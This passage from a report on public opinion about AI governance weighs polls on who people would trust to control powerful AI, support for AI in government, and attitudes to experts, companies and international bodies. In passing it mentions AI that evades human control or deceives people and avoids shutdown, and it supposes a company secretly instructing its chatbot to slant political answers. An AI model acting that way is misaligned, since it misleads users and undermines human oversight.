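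Between 82% and 86% agreed with the statements about human control, which mention no drawbacks. Agreement was much lower for shared international safety standards, with 55% in favour and 26% against. That question included opponents' warnings that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies and that China might carry on without restrictions. The warnings may have reduced support, or fewer people may have liked the idea to begin with.

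A better-controlled comparison concerns a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, which the institute tested in the same way as the ban on local data centres. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards, including measures to stop AI from evading human control. This 42-point drop is more than twice the one for data centres. Many voters apparently wanted the risk dealt with and didn't much mind how.

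That should also affect how we read the 82% who agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, the statement is close to the temporary ban. Yet at least 61% of the sample agreed with it and didn't choose the ban when safeguards were available. They may not have noticed the similarity, or they may think good safeguards would provide that proof.

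The institute's use of an opt-in panel probably doesn't explain the general wish for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March of that year, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support for at least some oversight seems hard to shift, but how many people back a particular measure depends heavily on the alternatives offered.

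### Who should control superintelligence?

A user of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, reported two very small experiments meant to change opinions about sharing control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human (mikko, in *mikko's shortform*). In one, 39 Americans considered whom they would trust with sole control, until most concluded that nobody should have it. In the other, 40 imagined being the US president after a Chinese AI breakthrough and had to decide whether to order a military strike. Neither exercise detectably changed participants' views on international cooperation.

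Average agreement that no single country should have sole control was already above 6 on a seven-point scale, so it could rise by less than a point. If each group had about 20 people and their answers had a standard deviation of one point, a difference would have needed to be at least about 0.6 points to be statistically significant. The exercise could easily have persuaded people without producing a significant result.

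A reader of the post objected that people would say the same about sole control of anything. That seems right, since most people would probably not want one country to control any powerful technology forever. Agreement with a joint international project in place of a race, which averaged 5.6 to 6.1, is more informative because it concerns a definite proposal that people could reject. Even so, mikko goes too far in suggesting that public opinion is probably not the bottleneck for cooperation, because people who agree about cooperation in principle can make opposite choices in a crisis. In the war scenario, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorized the strike, though their views on cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. If only half of the participants read the scenario, each percentage comes from about ten people, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

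A nearly identical scenario did appear to change people's predictions. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. Those who had read the scenario gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher. For example, they gave a 20% chance of moving most AI research into a joint project, compared with 13% among those who hadn't read it. Chance alone would produce a combined difference this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.040). The sample was small and came from one unusual community, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The study also measured how likely people thought cooperation was, not how much they wanted it.

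The agreement in these experiments would probably disappear if respondents had to choose between cooperation and national freedom of action. Fox News (2026) gave 1,002 randomly selected registered voters that choice in May. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently, and independents were evenly divided. A voter can believe that no country should have sole control of superintelligence and still not want their own country to wait for the others.

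## Who is most willing to hand over power, and why?

People's views of politics give some clue to why some would let an AI govern. In Germany, people who think politics should simply deliver what the public wants were more open than others to AI making politicians' decisions. So were people who would happily leave politics to the professionals, but those who wanted experts in charge were no more open to it than anyone else. Researchers disagree about the role of distrust in politicians, partly because some ask about an AI that works for the government and others about one that replaces it.

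Five explanations come up repeatedly, and they predict different groups of supporters.

| Explanation | Who should be most willing to let an AI govern |
|---|---|
| Disgust with politicians | People who distrust parliament, parties and government |
| Belief in expertise | People who would also hand decisions to human experts |
| Wish for a strong leader | People who would let a leader ignore parliament and the courts |
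| Liking for technology | People who are keen on AI in general, even if they are content with their politicians |
| Wish not to be bothered | People who want somebody else to deal with politics |

One person can fit several rows, so a survey can separate the explanations only by measuring several of these attitudes in the same people.

### Fair decisions, and little part in making them

The best-known version of the last explanation comes from the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. In 2002 they argued that many Americans want fair decisions from people who have nothing to gain, and would rather not help make them or watch the arguments. They called this "stealth democracy", a process that works "efficiently, objectively and without commotion or disagreement" and that impartial experts or business people could run.

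A stealth democrat might consider an AI an even better candidate if they believe it is impartial, since it has no career to advance or relatives to favor. Someone who thinks the AI serves the interests of the company that built it has no reason to prefer it to a politician.

Surveys in other countries have found many stealth democrats. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, cites studies that put them at a quarter to a third of Finns and more than a third of people in Spain and the United Kingdom. Bertsou and Pastorella (2016), in *Technocratic attitudes*, report that in Finland and the Netherlands they tend to be less satisfied, less trusting and less educated than other people. However, the same Finnish and Dutch studies found growing support for direct democracy, which seems inconsistent with wanting to stay out of politics.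 Perhaps many of these people would welcome almost any alternative to their current politicians. It is hard to tell because the usual measures of stealth democracy include discontent with political elites, so they don't separate disgust with politicians from a wish to avoid politics.

In the latest Global Dialogues round, 12.1% of participants wanted to hand over their community's decisions. That is a smaller share than stealth democracy would predict, which also gives some reason to doubt the theory.

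### Experts instead of the government

Bertsou and Pastorella studied technocratic attitudes, meaning support for rule by experts, using answers from 26,227 people in 27 European Union countries to the 2008 European Values Survey. In 19 of the countries, more than half of respondents thought that "having experts, not government, make decisions" according to what the experts think best would be a good way to run the country. The share ranged from about 20% to 90% across the 27 countries.

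The results are odds ratios. If someone has a 50% chance of supporting expert rule, the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.475 reduces those odds to 0.475 to 1, which is a chance of 0.475 / 1.475, or 32%. The last column of the table gives the resulting chance for each factor, calculated the same way.

| Factor | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more trust in the national government, parliament and parties | 0.475 | 32% |
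| One unit more belief that democracy works well | 0.542 | 35% |
| One unit more trust in the EU | 1.128 | 53% |
| One unit more interest in politics | 0.912 | 48% |
| Being 40 years older | 0.85 | 46% |
| Living in a formerly communist country | 2.75 | 73% |

Distrust of national politicians clearly goes with support for experts, as the disgust explanation predicts. Bertsou and Pastorella say this distrust has an even stronger effect than doubts about democracy itself, but that comparison depends on how large a unit is on each scale. People who trust the EU, which many people regard as a government of experts, are slightly more supportive of experts.

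The legacy of communism could explain support for rule by experts in two ways. People may dislike parties because a party once ruled them, or they may miss a system that left decisions to officials. If they missed that system, people old enough to remember it should support experts most. Age made no difference in formerly communist countries, so Bertsou and Pastorella favour the first explanation.

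More recent figures come from a 2023 survey of 24 countries in Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems*.

| System | Median share who call it a good way to govern |
|---|---|
| Elected representatives make the laws | 77% |
| Citizens vote directly on major issues | 70% |
| Experts, not elected officials, make decisions | 58% |
| A strong leader decides without interference from parliament or courts | 26% |
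| The military rules | 15% |

Respondents could approve of as many systems as they liked. In a country that matched the medians for elected representatives (77%) and for experts (58%), at least 35% of people would have to approve of both, because the two figures add up to 135%. Many people who approve of expert rule are therefore not rejecting elections. Far fewer people count as committed technocrats under stricter measures. König cites a study of nine European democracies in which they ranged from 6.5% of the population in Germany to 19% in Greece.

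Support for rule by experts has also risen in most of the countries since 2017. Greece had one of the largest increases, although Greeks were among the most opposed in 2008. Pew Research Center suggests that the pandemic played a part. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled it well, 59% approved of expert rule, compared with 35% of those who thought the officials had handled it badly. If people judge expert rule by how experts have recently performed, their views of AI rule may come to depend on their recent experience with chatbots.

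### Does the strong leader have the same supporters?

Donald Kendal saw an "AI strong man mentality" in the Heartland results. This idea could be tested, but neither König's survey nor the British and Japanese survey discussed below asked about strong leaders, so the evidence is indirect.

People who approve of a strong leader and people who support AI in public administration appear to be mostly different groups, though they may overlap. In a 2023 survey of 24 countries, approval of a strong leader was higher among people with less education in 15 countries and among people with lower incomes in 11. Support for AI in public administration is higher among university graduates in Germany, Britain and Japan.

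Ideology fits Kendal's idea a little better. People on the right were less likely to call a strong leader a very bad idea in 13 of the 18 countries where Pew measured ideology. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports that the most right-wing British respondents rated AI for routine tasks about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than the most left-wing, other things being equal. The gap was smaller in Japan, and Japanese support for AI in parliament was the same across the political spectrum, according to Brunel University of London's *As the UK government expands its use of AI* (2025).

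Support for strong leaders also depends on who the leader is likely to be. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) reports that more Democrats than Republicans approved of such leaders in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Republican support rose after Donald Trump returned to office. In the Rutgers survey, confidence in AI to act in the public interest shifted with the presidency in much the same way. Many voters would probably change their minds about government control of a powerful AI whenever the other party won.

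### What Germans think democracy is for

König's survey is the most thorough attempt to test several of these explanations together. It covered 1,115 people aged 18 to 74 from an online panel representative of the German population. They first read a short text about AI, which listed cases where it already assists or replaces professionals. They then rated six uses of AI in government from 1 to 5, bearing in mind that the technology would probably improve. The six uses form three pairs:

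- In administration, AI performs routine tasks or complex ones.
- In assisting politics, AI helps to prepare political decisions or helps members of parliament to make them.
- In replacing politicians, AI takes decisions for them or stands for election itself.

Support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine administrative work averaged above the midpoint of 3. Support for replacing politicians was very low. König calls it "respectable" that 10% of respondents scored 3 or higher, but some of them were neutral.

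By contrast, about 45% of Germans approved of giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm in IE University's 2021 poll. König points out that the IE question also proposed fewer human parliamentarians, which may appeal to people with no interest in AI. König's respondents, like those in the Heartland poll, had improving technology in mind, so assuming that technology will improve isn't enough by itself to produce high support.

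To find out what people wanted from democracy, König measured support for five ideas of it. A dispute over a new bypass shows how they differ:

- **Liberal-democratic:** Drivers and villagers should argue it out, and the losers must be able to reopen the question later.
- **Populist:** The people have one true will, and politicians should carry it out directly.
- **Technocratic:** Experts know whether the road makes sense, so they should decide.
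- **Post-democratic:** Professional politicians should settle it among themselves, and they needn't hold firm views about roads.
- **Majoritarian-relativist:** No view is better than another, so the government should build the road if most people want it and stop if they change their minds.

König measured the liberal-democratic idea with eight statements and each of the others with three. König also measured satisfaction with democracy, alienation from politics, trust in five institutions and optimism about AI outside politics, then estimated how each attitude related to support while holding the others constant.

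| Attitude | AI in administration | AI assisting politics | AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Little or no link | Little or no link | Lower support, the strongest link among the five ideas |
| Populist | Little or no link | Little or no link | Lower support |
| Technocratic | No link | No link | No link |
| Post-democratic | Little or no link | Little or no link | Higher support |
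| Majoritarian-relativist | Little or no link | Little or no link | Higher support |
| Satisfaction with democracy | No clear link | No clear link | Lower support |
| AI optimism | Higher support, by far the strongest link | Higher support, by far the strongest link | Higher support, but less than half as strong |
| Variation explained by everything measured | 41% | 35% | 16% |

The coefficients König plots lie roughly between −0.2 and 0.6, so a one-unit difference in any single attitude is associated with a difference of at most about 0.6 points in support. Most of the variation in support for replacing politicians remains unexplained.

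Support for the milder uses of AI depends mostly on whether people like the technology. This explains little, since people who think AI is good will tend to think it is good in a tax office. People's ideas of democracy matter only when the AI would replace politicians. An AI that tracks public opinion and acts on it would suit people who think politics should just give the public what it wants, as well as people who don't want to think about politics. People who value debating a decision, such as whether to build a bypass, would see no point in the debate if an AI calculated the answer.

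The two halves of stealth democracy therefore seem to relate differently to accepting AI in place of politicians. The post-democratic idea, which is close to the wish not to be bothered, is associated with it, but belief in experts isn't. König suggests that people picture human experts when they say they want experts in charge. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter summarized in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offer a possible reason to prefer humans. Both kinds of rule are meant to produce efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make decisions harder to understand and question.

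I would be wrong to treat the technocratic result as settled, however, to judge from König's own checks.

 

Technocratically minded people were more favourable to AI that assists politicians, but this link disappeared when König controlled for their general opinion of AI. If faith in expertise makes people like AI, that control hides part of the effect of faith in expertise. One of the three technocratic statements, used alone, also had a weak positive link with support.

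### Does distrust make people want an AI?

The World Economic Forum's article on the 2019 European poll connects support for AI decisions with mistrust of politicians. König concludes that discontent has little to do with this support, but his evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests. People who were less satisfied with democracy were somewhat more willing to replace politicians, and trust in institutions showed a similar pattern when König tested it without the other measures of discontent. These measures overlap, so analyzing them together makes each look less important.

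Other studies find that people with more political trust are more favourable to AI. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara analysed answers from 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan, collected in November 2024. Other things being equal, British people with the most trust in government rated AI for routine administration about 0.8 points higher than those with the least. In Japan the gap was about 0.5 points. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times for *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (2026). They found that people with more political trust, especially trust in the EU, had more positive attitudes to AI.

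Differences in the AI's role explain most of this disagreement. An AI that processes tax returns is a government tool, so people who trust the government have more reason to accept it. An AI that replaces ministers appeals, if anything, to people who want ministers replaced. The British survey on AI in parliament fits this account, since trust in government correlated only with support for AI that helps politicians.

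Populists' willingness to hand over power is harder to predict. Ipsos (2025) describes populism as a call for both decisive leadership and direct popular control, and an AI ruler might provide the first but weaken the second. The populists in König's study opposed replacing politicians with AI, but he deliberately left hostility to elites out of his measure of populism. His result therefore applies to people who want politics to follow the popular will, but not necessarily to everyone who votes for a populist party.

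These findings are all correlations, and the influence can also run in the opposite direction. In experiments in the United States and Britain, people who read that AI replaces jobs then expressed less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Fear of AI could therefore lower both people's trust in politics and their opinion of AI, which would produce some of the link that Koivula and colleagues found. Their repeated surveys don't rule this out, because the link they report is a difference between people with lastingly high trust and people with lastingly low trust. The surveys don't show that someone who gains trust comes to like AI.

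Researchers could better test the disgust explanation by reminding a random half of a sample about a political scandal before asking everyone about AI government. They could also follow the same people through a political upheaval. Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026) reports that satisfaction with democracy in South Korea rose from 28% to 61% in a year, after an impeachment and a change of president. If disgust drives support for AI government, that support should have fallen there over the same year.

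König thinks it very unlikely that people will call for an AI to rescue them if their faith in politics declines. A single survey can't establish that, because it compares contented and discontented people at one moment and doesn't follow people as their faith declines.

### Age and sex

| Study | What people judged | Older people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsou and Pastorella, 27 EU countries, 2008 | Rule by experts | Slightly less favourable, except in formerly communist countries | No clear difference |
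| König, Germany | AI in administration | More favourable | Less favourable |
| Pickering and colleagues, Britain, 2024 | AI for routine administration | About 0.3 points lower per 40 years | 0.43 points lower |
| Pickering and colleagues, Japan, 2024 | AI for routine administration | About 0.2 points lower per 40 years | 0.21 points lower |

Women were about as willing as men to hand power to experts but less willing to see AI in government offices, which suggests that they were reluctant about AI rather than about delegation. In Britain, more than half of this gap disappeared when Pickering and colleagues compared people with similar fears, hopes and confidence about AI. In Japan the gap hardly shrank, so Japanese women must have some other reason.

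The age results are less contradictory than they seem. König found that older Germans liked administrative AI more than younger Germans who were similarly optimistic about AI. But younger Germans were more optimistic, so this doesn't mean that older Germans liked administrative AI more overall. In Britain, the age difference disappears in the same kind of comparison. Younger people's greater openness to AI in government offices seems to come mostly from liking AI. The Heartland poll also found younger people more open to AI control of policy, but false answers may have exaggerated the difference.

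König suggests that women and less educated people are warier because automation threatens their jobs more. Generative AI has since become able to do much of the work graduates do, which should have made them warier too. Yet in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, British graduates still rated AI for routine administration 0.45 points higher than non-graduates did, and Japanese graduates rated it 0.31 points higher. Either graduates didn't yet feel threatened, or their higher ratings had little to do with job security.

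## Whom would the public trust to control powerful AI?

Many people who would welcome AI in government offices simply like the technology, but may not like whoever controls it. According to figures from Agnew, participants in the 2025 Global Dialogues trusted chatbots far more than the companies that make them.

| | Trust | Distrust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 15.5% | 27.9% |
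| AI companies | 34.6% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two. At least 22% of participants must trust chatbots but not the companies, since 56.6% trust chatbots and only 34.6% trust the companies.

The Collective Intelligence Project asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but asked whether AI companies do what is right. The second question sets a higher bar, because a company can serve its customers well and still do wrong by its workers or neighbours. Still, people trusted chatbots more than AI companies in three separate rounds of about 1,000 people each, and the gap is too big for the difference in wording to explain all of it. Only family doctors and public research institutions earned more trust than chatbots.

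The gap matters because a company can change its chatbot. It writes the chatbot's standing instructions, decides how to retrain it and can replace it with a different model overnight. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about local politics every week and trusts it because its answers seem fair. If the company then instructs the chatbot to play down criticism of a law that suits the company, the user may not notice the change, and the company gains influence over someone who would never have asked the company for advice.

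An AI government would raise the same problem on a larger scale. People who think AI could decide better than politicians may be picturing their chatbot, but the power would go to whoever gives the AI its instructions. They might lose their trust in AI if reminded of this. In the British experiment on public offices, trust in government fell by one point on a seven-point scale when the story about a beneficial AI included the detail that its rules were secret.

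### The people who run the companies

Americans' confidence in AI companies is low on most measures. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before, though that figure covers any business that uses AI, not only those that build it. Most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, but they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*).

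Young Americans don't trust AI executives much either. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% didn't trust Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, and 79% didn't trust the investor Peter Thiel. The figures were 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35%.

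Some of this distrust probably reflects unfamiliarity rather than hatred. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, published a poll of about 1,800 people in which 44% had no opinion of Altman, 26% viewed him favourably and 30% unfavourably. Only 18% had no opinion of Zuckerberg, and 49% viewed him unfavourably. Yet in the CNBC poll the two men were almost equally distrusted. The CNBC respondents were younger, which may account for some of the difference. But when a poll asks only whether people trust someone, those who have never heard of him will tend to say no. That is still a valid answer to the question of who should control powerful AI, since few people would hand it to a stranger.

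Asking about AI leaders as a group, as YouGov does in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), avoids naming people respondents may not know. But someone who has heard only of Musk will base their answer on him.

### "None of the above"

The RAND survey is the most direct attempt to find out whom the public would trust to control powerful AI, if not the companies. It offered people the six possible controllers described at the start of this report. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 American adults through RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population.

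Respondents first rated, on a scale up to 10, how important it is for a responsible body to oversee the most capable AI, meaning systems at least about as able as humans, and to watch for safety problems. Of these respondents, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. The word "responsible" makes it easy to agree, because hardly anyone would prefer an irresponsible body.

Respondents found it much harder to say whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose something else, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, while private firms and the US government got moderate support.

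Sargent and colleagues' discussion ranks the answers without giving percentages, but it implies a minimum for "none". Call its share *n*. The two partnerships together got more than half of the remaining answers, so the more popular of them got more than a quarter of the remainder, and "none" beat it:

*n* > (1 − *n*) / 4, and therefore *n* > 20%.

So more than one American in five declined to name anybody on the list.

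Sargent and colleagues treat people who chose "none" as having no opinion. There is some support for this. The list had no "don't know", so anyone without a view had to pick another answer. People who cared less about American leadership in AI were also more likely to choose "none" over any of the controllers, as you would expect if they weren't very interested in the subject. GovAI's *Appendix C* also reports that, in an earlier American survey, inattention was associated with a type of non-response measured partly by whether people ticked "none of the above". But that was a different question, and people can choose "none" out of inattention on one question and suspicion on another.

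The other reading is that people meant it when they were asked whom they trusted most and said none of them. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, also supports this reading. One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 26% among those who knew most about what AI can already do, so a lack of attention to AI can't explain the distrust in that survey.

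A third possibility is that the list left out the controller they wanted. It included no scientists, who do very well in other polls. Someone who would put university researchers in charge could reasonably tick "none of the above".

This group probably includes people with no opinion, people who think nobody should run such systems, and people who would prefer independent scientists. The survey can't separate them because it didn't offer those views as separate answers. The proportions matter a good deal, because people with no opinion may come to accept whatever arrangement exists, while people who distrust every candidate start out thinking that none of them is entitled to run these systems.

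The survey supports the claim that many Americans are open to a multinational body, but not that most of them want one. Sargent and colleagues add together the votes for the two partnerships and conclude that Americans favour "collaborative" control. But a public-private partnership could consist entirely of the US government and American companies, so one could just as well add its votes to those for the US government and private firms, and conclude that Americans favour control at home.

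### The winner depends on the list

Other polls have offered different candidates for slightly different jobs.

| Poll of Americans | The job | Most popular answer | How companies did | How the federal government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025 | Manage and operate the AI | None of the above | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Determine whether and how to develop it | International scientific organizations | Fourth | Second or third, as "regulatory agencies" |
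| Anthropic (2026), late 2025 | Make decisions about how it is developed and used | Independent experts, 43% | 15% | 20% |
| Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development* | Oversee it | The tech industry, 28% | 28% | Congress 24%, president 11% |

Unlike the others, the last row puts the industry first, mainly because the poll it comes from split government into three options. In that Fox News poll of 1,001 randomly selected registered voters, 61% wanted some part of government to do the job, including 26% who chose state governments and others who chose Congress or the president. The poll also didn't offer scientists or an international body as options.

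Younger voters in that poll were among those who preferred the industry to oversee itself, yet 18-to-34-year-olds distrusted every executive CNBC named. Young people may distinguish the industry from its bosses, or they may think Congress would be worse.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel. AI companies were the least trusted institution on the list. An AI company has no obvious motive to report this, which makes it more believable, although Anthropic favours some regulation, so the result isn't entirely against its interests. In the same survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. International bodies also got 20%, and state and local government 19%. So a large share of Americans want the government involved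 without trusting it to decide, much as people want police forces they don't entirely trust because they would trust the alternatives less. Support for government action in a poll is therefore little evidence that people would accept the government as sole controller. The same applies to the AP-NORC poll, in which eight in ten wanted their government to keep AI under human control, because the question didn't specify whose control it would be.

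Experts rank first whenever they are on the list, as they did in 2019. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and mixed bodies to develop and manage AI in the public interest. University researchers were the most trusted to build AI, at 50%, followed by the US military at 49%, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). The newer lists in the table leave out the military, so it is unclear whether it would still rank as high.

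"Independent experts" is a flattering description that doesn't specify an institution. A body that controlled the most powerful AI would need a budget, a way of appointing its members and somebody to enforce its decisions, and people might then start to see it as another part of the government. I suspect people trust university researchers partly because researchers don't have this kind of power now.

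### Worry about China

RAND asked respondents to rate American leadership in AI, and how concerned they would be if China led instead, on a scale from 0 to 10. On each question, 72% answered 6 or higher. Sargent and colleagues estimated how each of these attitudes relates to the choice of controller, holding age, sex, income and the other attitudes constant.

Their method, a multinomial logit, compares each answer with "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about China multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over "none" by about 1.14, and the odds of choosing private firms by about 1.11. There was no clear effect on the other answers. These are small steps, but they accumulate. Take a woman born between 1965 and 1979 with a household income of $50,000 to $99,999, who rates both monitoring and American leadership at 8. The published coefficients give these predictions for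 her:

| Her answer | If her concern about China is 2 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 48% | 30% |
| Public-private partnership | 17% | 22% |
| US government | 6% | 17% |
| Private firms | 4% | 9% |
| None of the above | 25% | 22% |

Worry about China nearly triples her chance of choosing the US government, but a multinational partnership is still her most likely choice. The predictions are rough. The 18-point fall in the first row is especially uncertain because the coefficient behind it could easily be zero, which would make the fall about 10 points.

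People who thought monitoring very important leaned instead towards multinational partnerships, though they were also somewhat more likely to choose the US government over "none". Many people hold both attitudes, and which one influences their choice more may depend on what is in the news.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which draws on the same survey, reports that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but weren't more worried about China. The worry seems to be about China in general. If so, a crisis over trade or Taiwan could move Americans towards national control of AI even if AI itself hadn't changed. RAND funded this work from its operating income and philanthropic gifts.

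These results are correlations, so they don't prove that making someone more worried would change their answer.

### Who should write the rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, took the question outside the United States with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, at least 2,000 in each. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, which varied in three ways:

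- The aim was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Each participant judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each topic, they read a short text about benefits and risks.

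People cared most about whether the rules were aimed at safety, and not very much about who wrote them. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Government rules had an advantage of only about 3 points over rules by firms, as did international rules over national ones. The computer never paired two identical proposals, so any given feature differed in about 57% of pairs. This implies that when safety was paired directly with innovation, people chose safety about 60% of the time. In the equivalent pairs, they chose government rules over firms' rules, and international rules over national ones, about 53% of the time.

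The small preferences also conceal real disagreement between countries.

| Country | Government or technology firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
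| United States | Government | No clear preference |

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are the two whose publics don't prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where people's views also follow their country's competitive position. This pattern fits the RAND results fairly well. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to build international control on public demand, because those are the two governments whose participation an agreement would most require.

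The preference for government over firms may be even weaker. Compared with the first topic people saw, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. If the average was about 3 points, people had hardly any preference in the first topic. Perhaps reading about AI in policing and warfare made them warier of leaving workplace AI to firms. The preference for international rules was more robust, although it too was stronger in the third topic.

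Only 61% of respondents passed a fairly demanding attention check, but the results were much the same when those who failed were excluded, with slightly stronger preferences.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' approaches to regulating AI don't match what citizens want, and that the American approach fits worst. Their evidence supports this on safety and the role of government, but not on the US government's preference for national rules, because their American respondents had no clear view either way. They found that even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. Most people would apparently accept several ways of regulating AI, which is evidence against a serious conflict between governments and their publics.

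The experiment is also about rules rather than control of the systems themselves. A person may want international safety rules and still be horrified by an international laboratory that has the world's only powerful AI.

### A government for the whole world

The closest evidence on a proposal that large is about world government rather than AI. Between 2017 and 2021, the political scientists Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about the idea. Great Transition Network's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* briefly describes the experiment. Some respondents read about a world government with no further description. Others read about one that would be democratic, one that would deal only with global issues such as climate change and war, or one that would be both.

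Ghassim and Pauli surveyed people in 17 countries that contain 54% of the world's population. Majorities rejected a world government only when it was presented without further description and each country was given equal weight regardless of population. Describing the government as democratic or as focused on global issues raised support significantly. EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues* reports that overwhelming majorities in countries across the world supported a government with both features. The United States was the exception, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament.

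The random assignment makes it fairly clear that the descriptions produced this result, which is remarkable for an idea that most diplomats regard as hopeless. It is less clear how people understood the descriptions. Calling almost any proposal "democratic" would make it more appealing. A world government elected by one person, one vote would give India and China enormous influence, and a European who approved of the idea may not have considered that. Whether the idea has majority support without those descriptions depends on whether one counts countries or people, and the founders of a world government would have to make the same choice.

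A newer poll had a similar result. In September 2025, a survey in 101 countries asked about a world parliament, and opponents outnumbered supporters in only 16 of them, according to Democracy Without Borders' *2026 World Parliament Survey Report* (2026). In 11 of those 16, the largest group was neutral. The organization paid for the survey and wants a world parliament, so polls worded by others would be a useful check. The many neutral answers suggest that a lot of people had never thought about the idea.

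The experiment gives some reason to think people would accept a global authority more readily if its powers were confined to AI and they had a vote in it. The usual proposals, such as an inspectorate or a joint laboratory, would be confined to AI but wouldn't give people a vote. They would answer to their member governments, some of which aren't elected. The one exception is the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

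### Fear of concentrated power, and the wish for a say

Pollsters rarely ask people directly about the concentration of power. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, 74% of American adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, cites both figures in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

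In the later survey, 65% said that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. For AI at the level of human experts, 63% said the same about a "massive concentration of wealth and power". All six risks of superhuman AI, including human extinction, got similar shares, between 61% and 66%. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so there is little sense in ranking the risks, though the institute presents replacement and extinction as the top reasons. Respondents who dislike the whole idea of superhuman AI will presumably choose every reason against it.

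The survey also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried about concentrated power. Of those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 75% called it a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But their worry may have raised their scores. The test asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who already think AI is dangerous would correctly answer yes without knowing anything else about it. The gap therefore doesn't show that people become more worried as they learn more. Low scorers also differed in their first choice to determine the development of advanced AI, which was the companies developing it.

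Someone who fears concentrated power and distrusts the available controllers might want the public to decide. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry opposed in his failed run for Congress. Bores wants the Democratic Party to agree on a position on AI, and told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

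Few voters of either party will side with billionaires against the American public, so agreement between the parties on that choice probably reflects their views of billionaires more than their views of AI. It also doesn't settle how the public would decide. A referendum, an act of Congress or a citizens' assembly would give people a say, but each would leave somebody else in charge of the AI from day to day.

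The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. A controller that most people distrust could therefore stay in place for a long time, because voters who want it removed choose candidates based on the other 12 issues.

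## What have people done when an AI stood for office or set the rules?

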